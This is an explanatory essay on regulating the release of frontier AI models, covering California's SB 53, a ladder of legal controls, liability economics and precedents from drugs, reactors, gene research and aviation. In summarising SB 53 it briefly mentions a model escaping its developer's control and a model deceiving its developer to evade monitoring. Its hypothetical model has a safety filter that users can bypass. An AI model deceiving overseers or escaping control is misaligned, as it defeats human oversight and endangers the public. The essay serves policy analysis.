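# Controlling the release of powerful AI by law: the arguments, the legal limits and the design of the rules

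## What it means to control the release of an AI model by law

Controlling the release of AI by law means giving a public authority a say in whether, when and on what terms a developer may make a powerful AI model available to others. For most of the technology's history, developers have made that decision alone. The dispute is over whether they should continue to do so, and on what grounds the state may refuse a release. Governments settled these questions for new drugs and nuclear reactors decades ago. Those rules fit AI models awkwardly because a model is a computer file, and a developer cannot get a file back once strangers have copied it.

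### What a developer releases

The AI models discussed here are essentially very long lists of numbers. At the start of training, the numbers are close to random. The developer's computers repeatedly run the model on text, images or code, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

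Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers work it out from the size of the model and its training data, or from the hours their chips ran. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, and a statute needs a fixed definition, so legislators usually use training compute instead. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

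SB 53 also defines the danger narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, so the definition focuses on marginal risk, the danger that the model adds to what people could do without it.

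A model can pass through five stages, and the developer's power to go back shrinks along the way.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff who test interim versions | Everything: it can stop the run and delete the weights |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Further use, but not harm already done or weights already stolen |
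| Limited access | Chosen customers, partners and testers | Access, at any time |
| Public access | Anyone, through a website or programming interface | Access, at any time, with more disruption to users |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides the same range into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and finds that, throughout the range, openness lets outsiders audit and study a system but makes it harder to control. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests and cut off a customer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that a developer that starts with a few customers can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. Once the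 weights are published, the developer can no longer do any of this, and users can remove the safety filters more easily.

Giving the weights to a few trusted recipients is an unreliable compromise, because any of them can pass the file on. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Size offers some protection, because the largest models do not run on an ordinary computer, but a well-funded group can still run them.

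When a model counts as released depends on how the law defines release. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, but giving an outside evaluator access does not count. The European Commission explains that the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to providers who place a model on the Union market, wherever they are based. A law that covered only release would leave out a model's use inside the company, so SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

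### The ladder of controls

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that staged release and hosted access are decisions a developer makes about its own interface. The law becomes involved when someone outside the company gains a say. The possible legal controls, roughly from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, incident reporting, outside audit, prior approval, emergency orders and outright bans.

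Suppose a company called Tarn, with annual revenue of $2 billion, has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its testers have found that the model, Tarn-4, will give expert-level help with a biological weapon to a user who words the request cleverly. Tarn has added a filter that stops most such requests. The company wants to give the public access to the model in six weeks.

**Disclosure.** Under SB 53, Tarn must publish a safety framework that describes how it measures catastrophic risks and what it does about them. By the day of release, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. Tarn may then release the model, but a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If Tarn promised in its framework not to release a model with this ability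 behind a leaky filter, releasing Tarn-4 breaks the law and exposes Tarn to civil penalties. Tarn can weaken the promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

**Incident reporting.** SB 53 requires Tarn to report a critical safety incident to the government within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents are harms that have already happened, such as deaths or injuries after a theft of weights or a loss of control. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Worrying results in Tarn's own tests are not on the list, so reporting can help prevent a repeat of an accident but does little to prevent the first one.

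**Outside audit.** An outside auditor now checks Tarn's work. For example, a June 2026 draft bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, and violations could cost up to $1 million each per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Such an auditor might well find that the filter fails more often than Tarn claims. But the auditor would only check Tarn against its own plan, and if audits happen every six months, the next one may come long after a release that is six weeks away.

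Under **prior approval**, also called licensing, release is illegal until an authority agrees, so Tarn must file its evidence and wait. An official who judges the filter too weak can keep Tarn-4 off the market before it hurts anybody. The drawbacks are that every model in the class is delayed, including harmless ones, and that the system depends on officials who can assess the evidence. A milder version lets Tarn go ahead unless the authority objects. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have sought a federal power to block releases. Such a power would not necessarily require every developer to ask first.

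The review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 resembles an approval process, but it gives the government no power to refuse a release. According to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials who reviewed Tarn-4 this way could tell Tarn that the filter leaks, but Tarn could still release the model.

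An **emergency order** is a temporary command about a particular model, and it can come after release. Suppose that two weeks after launch, somebody finds a phrase that defeats the filter every time. If Tarn-4 runs only on Tarn's servers, an order to suspend it can take effect within hours. If Tarn has published the weights, the order binds Tarn but leaves every downloaded copy running. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. The EU has a less abrupt power that is not confined to emergencies. Under the provision in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's AI Office may first open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of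 a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

A **ban** forbids a whole class of models, whatever the evidence about any one of them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Tarn-4 would presumably fall outside it. A ban based on training compute could have made the training run itself illegal, leaving no weights to steal or leak. It would also leave Tarn no chance to show that a better filter works.

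The ranking is based on the force of the command, not the total burden. A one-week suspension of one model burdens developers far less than a permanent licensing system for all models.

### Regulation before harm and liability after it

A government could instead let Tarn release what it likes and make it pay for any damage. Under this kind of liability, officials don't have to judge a technology that the developer understands better than they do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first favors liability, at least on technical matters, but the second and third raise problems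 for it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models how much care a party takes when it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because the most they can lose either way is $30,000. In the model, a party spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral party that is liable for any accident it causes, but whose assets *A* are smaller than *L*, minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead, so it spends too little on care.

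Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better filter would cost Tarn $100 million and cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The filter would be worth buying for society, since it would reduce the expected loss by $200 million. But Tarn has only $6 billion to lose. If it is liable however careful it was, the filter saves it an expected $60 million, so it won't buy it. Under negligence, a company that took proper care owes nothing, so buying the filter would spare Tarn its entire expected liability of $120 million, and it would pay the $100 million. Shavell likewise found that negligence reduces the problem, but not when a company's assets are small enough. With less than $5 billion, Tarn would skip the filter under either rule.

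Insurance alone is not enough to make the argument hold. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards insuring losses that the victims would otherwise bear, so that person may sensibly buy none.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether real AI companies could survive a liability of about $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the subject. He thinks it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and very plausible that it would bankrupt the smaller start-ups. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because both might raise more money. His figures date from mid-2025 and both companies have grown a great deal since, so a liability of that size is now mainly a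 worry for smaller developers. A disaster that caused several hundred billion dollars of harm, far more than insurers could cover, would put even the largest companies in Tarn's position. Trout also notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Legal scholars, including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, also argue that rules made in advance can prevent an injury, while a lawsuit can only compensate for it, according to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025). Regulators may still choose badly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumes that regulators know too little about the risk to set the right rules and that courts give too weak an incentive. He concludes that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying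 on either alone.

### Three questions of design

Any legislature that goes beyond liability has to decide who judges Tarn-4. It could choose Tarn itself, bound by its own framework, or a private auditor, a technical agency, a minister or a court. These differ in expertise and in how easily Tarn or a politician could pressure them. The legislature also has to set the threshold at which the rule applies, based on training compute, the developer's revenue or what the model can do in tests. And it has to give Tarn some right of appeal. An appeal that takes a year is of little use to a company whose model will be obsolete by then, but if the model can stay on sale during the appeal, the rule may do little to protect everyone else.

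As of December 2026, federal review of AI models in the United States is voluntary. It is based on *Executive Order 14409* (2026) and a White House testing framework. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Binding rules come from the EU and from states including California, New York and Illinois. Several bills are pending in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and lawmakers have not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws.

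## How drugs, reactors and gene research came under prior control, 1938–2013

Governments required prior approval for other dangerous products long before anyone proposed it for AI. The United States has required it for new drugs since 1938 and for privately owned nuclear reactors since 1954, long enough to see some of the harm it prevents and some of its drawbacks. Genetic engineers and flu researchers worked under looser rules, some of which they wrote themselves. Aircraft makers carry out much of their own certification on the government's behalf.

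### Drugs: from seizing bottles to proof of safety

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have shown the danger.

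The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and with help from state and local officials they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize the drug because the word "elixir" on its label implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution," Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

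A bill to replace the old drug law had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA, and the deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938. A company now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, which moved the burden of proof from the government to the maker. The government still had to act to block a drug, because the company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

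In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. Applications were approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond, so she had to keep telling Merrell that its application was incomplete. While she was withholding approval, foreign health officials linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies worldwide. The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

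Kelsey's refusal did not cover the tablets that Merrell had already handed out, because the law exempted drugs distributed for research. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million of them and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

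Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required explicit FDA approval for a new drug. The maker had to prove through well-controlled trials that the drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and had to submit a testing plan before giving it to people. In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster and has caused deaths ever since by reducing the supply of good drugs. They have a point about the proof of effectiveness, because thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had blocked it under the old law. But the ten American mothers got the drug through unsupervised research, a gap that the 1962 law did close.

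The law also made the FDA review the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938. The agency eventually judged about a third of them ineffective, but the review took far longer than refusing them at the start would have. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, a drug may stay on the market while its case is open. The agency issued one of its final decisions in May 2026, and a few cases are still open.

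### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the best-known estimate of the drugs that Americans lost. From 1951 to 1962 companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

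*n = a + bX + cP − kN*

Here *n* is the number of new chemical entities in a year, *X* and *P* are measures of prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, *N* is the number of such drugs already introduced, and the other letters are constants. When he put in the figures for later years, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He blamed the law for the entire gap. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. By Seidman's summary, patients saved about $100 million a year and lost $350 million to $450 million. The calculation left out any gain in safety.

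The gap is the weak point because it includes the effects of anything that changed after 1962 and was not in the equation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several possible factors: chemists may have used up the easy discoveries, safety science had become more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

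Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Assuming that American productivity would have fallen at the British rate without the 1962 law, they estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. This method probably understates the effect, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet American rules. The law was therefore a major reason new drugs became scarcer, but probably not the only one.

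People also disagreed about whether the missing drugs were valuable. The FDA told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had held steady. The subcommittee's chairman, Gaylord Nelson, challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist, and that his case depended as much on drugs that nobody had developed. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

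Peltzman's estimate of the savings may be too low, however. He thought few of the drugs sold before 1962 were ineffective, while the FDA's review put the share at about a third. Much of the difference may arise because Peltzman counted only new chemical entities, while the review also covered combinations of existing drugs. He acknowledged that medical experts heavily criticized these combinations.

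Some of the delay came from the way officials ran the system. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff members told Seidman that one skeptical official had been able to block them. Approvals improved once management accepted the problem, as Wardell acknowledged in 1974. But officials still had more incentive to refuse a drug than to approve it. Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. Patients seldom know when an unapproved drug would have helped them, so they are less likely to testify before Congress than people injured by a bad drug.

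Applications also grew longer. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968. The cost of preparing such long applications is hardest to recover on a drug for a rare disease, and *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs to the years after the 1962 law. Approval can be faster in a crisis. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which also suggests how much harm an ordinary delay would have done.

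### Reactors: one agency to promote and to license

Congress introduced licensing for private nuclear reactors in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, without an accident to prompt it. Until then the US government had a near monopoly on nuclear technology. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that Congress ended the monopoly partly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. The act let private companies own reactors, but a company needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant and later a license to load fuel and run it. The commission could grant the permit on "reasonable assurance" of safety and settle the remaining technical questions during construction.

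The same law also required the commission to encourage the industry. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type with little operating history, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The commission granted the permit even though its own panel of outside experts had reservations. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but the plant contained the radioactivity. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

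Nuclear construction became much more expensive over this period. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's cumulative nuclear capacity doubled. For one common design, 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision on site. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites the same figure and reports that most observers blame growing regulation. But Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only part of the rising cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, to safety rules, and they also point to falling productivity on building sites. The two causes are hard to separate, because new rules forced companies to redesign plants during construction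 and crews to redo their work.

The benefit of licensing is harder to measure, because no country has let private companies run commercial reactors without a license. Licensing did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. But the containment building there kept nearly all the radioactivity inside, and nobody has shown that radiation from an American commercial power plant killed a member of the public. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. This contrast is good evidence for requiring containment, but it does little to show whether the thousands of pages of other rules were worth the money. Any safety benefit from those rules also has to be weighed against deaths from coal smoke, because utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead.

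### Gene research: scientists and a city council

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The work had harmed no one, but some of them worried that altered bacteria might carry new diseases out of the laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Scientists broadly complied. They were acting on a suspected danger before anyone had proved it, which is the idea behind what is now called the precautionary principle.

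In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. The scientists agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, but riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

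Most of the people who assessed the risk at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and those who would live next to the laboratories had no vote. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard University planned a laboratory for some of the riskier work, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected. In July 1976 the city council asked for a halt to such experiments and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its members were local residents, including a nurse and a businessman, and none did gene research. They questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote this into law in February.

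The halt lasted about seven months. The residents came close to the scientists' position, so the review changed the safety rules only a little. The bigger change was that elected officials had established a right to decide, and that a panel without specialists had managed to assess a technical dispute.

None of the epidemics feared in 1974 occurred. Either the precautions worked or the danger was small, and most biologists came to believe the latter. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and it could do so without asking Congress to change a statute, so an overcautious start did fairly little harm.

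### Bird flu: whether to publish a finished paper

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. By 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, had each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. When Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, the experiments were already over and only the information could still be controlled.

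The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, and in December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to forbid publication, but the journals waited. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to a year.

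The board changed its mind in March 2012. It backed Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions had made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested, and supporters argued that the details could help health officials spot dangerous mutations in the wild. Officials had also found no workable way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. Both journals had published the papers in full by the end of June.

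The Dutch government had a stronger tool in the European export rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and got the license in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court, and in September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. The rules exempted basic scientific research, but the judges held that the exemption did not cover work with the practical aim of making a virus spread through the air. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether such a paper needed a license. For a time, though, a trade law had required prior approval for a scientific paper, and in 2026 the US government would use export controls on AI models.

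The dispute delayed the papers by several months and stopped some research for a year. No one has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to the papers. That doesn't settle who was right, because the risk was of a rare but very large disaster.

### Aircraft: certification by the maker's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

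The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. It also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. An auditor paid by an AI developer would face a similar conflict of interest.

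The FAA was also slow to use its emergency powers. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. American airlines could not use it again for 20 months. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

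Flying remained generally safe under delegation. Large American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, partly because of pilot training and incident reporting. The MAX is evidence of a specific weakness in delegated review, which is least reliable when a design has a new feature that the company understands and the regulator does not.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

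FDA inspectors recovered more than 97 percent of the sulfanilamide because it had been shipped in bottles, and the FAA could ground a few hundred aircraft. Neither method works on open weights, because people can copy them freely. Approval before release is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for drugs, and a mistaken approval is more harmful. The bird flu papers are a closer match, since nobody could have recalled them either. But a reader of those papers still needed a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus, while someone who downloads a model can run it on suitable hardware.

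Models also have many uses, whereas the FDA approves a drug for a stated condition and weighs its harm against the benefit to those patients. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukemia, and the agency later approved it, under tight restrictions, for a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer. Tarn-4, the imaginary model that could help with a biological weapon, might also write software and help chemists design medicines. An authority that refused its release would withhold all of those uses. It could allow hosted access for chosen customers, much as a prescription limits who may take a drug.

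The lack of an agreed safety test may be the biggest problem for prior approval of AI models. Animal tests would have shown that Massengill's solvent was poisonous, and a controlled trial can show whether a drug works for a given illness. No comparable test can show that a general-purpose model is safe, because a user may find a harmful request that no tester tried. Reactor licensing also began without an agreed safety test. In 1956 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's expert panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment." Within months the commission granted the Detroit permit despite the panel's reservations.

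## The moral arguments for and against state restraint

Without an agreed safety test, an official who blocks a model is acting on a suspicion. The developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful product before anyone has come to harm. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether a suspicion can justify blocking a model, and how strong it needs to be. Most of their arguments began in disputes about poisons, pollution, nuclear weapons and the internet.

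### Harm to other people

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a government may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. A case for stopping Tarn-4 follows easily:

1. The state may restrict what people do in order to prevent harm to others.
2. If Tarn releases the model behind a leaky filter, somebody may use it to hurt others.
3. The state may therefore restrict the release.

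This shows only that the state is allowed to act. Mill himself wrote that a risk of harm does not always justify interference. Any attack would also be carried out by one of Tarn's customers, against Tarn's wishes, rather than by Tarn itself.

Mill discussed a similar problem, the sale of poisons. He thought the government could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also buy it for innocent purposes. He opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses. He preferred to make the seller label the bottle and record the buyer's name, address and stated purpose. He also warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them.

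For Tarn-4, that approach would mean checking and recording customers, which Tarn can do while the model runs on its own servers. Once Tarn publishes the weights, there is no seller to keep the register. Mill's solution also relied on the police catching the occasional poisoner afterwards, which would be inadequate if the crime caused a pandemic. His principle therefore allows stricter rules for open weights than for hosted access, but it doesn't provide a threshold for unacceptable risk.

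### Risk without consent

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a stricter test in 2003. He argued that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians benefit from roads and many of them drive.

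The exception is essential because, as Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights*, an unqualified right against risk would have implausible consequences. Almost everything people do endangers somebody slightly. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, calls it implausible to exempt all risks below some fixed probability without considering the benefits. Requiring everyone's actual consent would not work either, because one objector could stop any new road or medicine.

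A farmer who has never used a computer would face the same pandemic as Tarn's shareholders. On Hansson's view, the farmer himself must gain, perhaps through cheaper medicine, and the system must be fair to him. Showing that the world gains on average isn't enough. This puts more of the burden on Tarn than Mill's principle does. It need not lead to a ban, because Tarn might meet these conditions by sharing the benefits more widely or by keeping the model on its own servers.

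Opponents of restraint can reply that a refusal also endangers the patients Tarn-4 might have helped. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and for them the farmer's claim is stronger than the patient's. But a government that forbids a willing company to supply a willing patient does more than fail to help, so this distinction doesn't clearly favor the regulator.

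### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires people to stop an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. Releasing Tarn-4 might cause serious harm, but blocking it might too, if researchers then miss a treatment for a deadly disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, usually the vivid ones, and overlook others.

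In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version. It uses a rule called maximin, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls for when this is rational:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
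3. The other options could lead to an outcome that nobody could accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so a far-fetched disaster scenario cannot justify a ban. These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection, since they support caution only where its worst result would be tolerable. Sunstein has also accepted special precautions against catastrophes, so he and Gardiner are closer than they first appear.

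Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of a pandemic caused with the help of AI. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* suggests that this is normal, because people make almost all real decisions under uncertainty and simplify when they treat the probabilities as known. But officials know something about how often Tarn's filter fails and how hard it is to grow a virus, and the more they learn, the less reason they have to ignore probabilities altogether.

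Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains is harder to accept, because a cancer patient cares a great deal about what a better model might discover. But if Tarn could fix the filter in three months, and the public could use an older model in the meantime, most people would lose little from a delay. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short delay much better than a permanent ban.

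Some philosophers doubt that any single precautionary principle works. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches common intuitions even about the environment, and proposes a few practices from navigation instead. A developer might similarly widen access slowly while its test results are unclear, without first choosing a general theory of precaution.

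### Ten developers deciding alone

Suppose a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, and ten developers have each built one. All ten care about the public and test carefully, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. So the chance that at least one releases is

*1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.*

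With twenty developers it would be 64 percent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

In their model, an action has a true value *V*. Each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is below zero by the typical size of an error, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four agents does so is about half. Agents who understood this would demand a margin of safety. When true values vary about as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error. With four agents, the threshold rises to the typical error itself.

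Real developers' errors are correlated, because they run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If all ten always made the same judgment, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 23 percent. So correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes a second opinion less useful. A majority of the ten would wrongly approve the model about three times in a million if their judgments were independent, but 5 percent of the time if their judgments were identical. A regulator that reruns the developers' tests therefore adds little, while one with different tests could catch an error that they all share.

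Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which agents become less willing to act alone, for instance by following a law or a majority vote. This is a good argument for common rules, even among developers with the best intentions. It works less well across borders, because when each country makes its own rules, the most permissive country can decide for the rest.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If a safe model needed approval from ten authorities, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would block it. This is a reason to have the authorities decide jointly rather than give each of them a veto.

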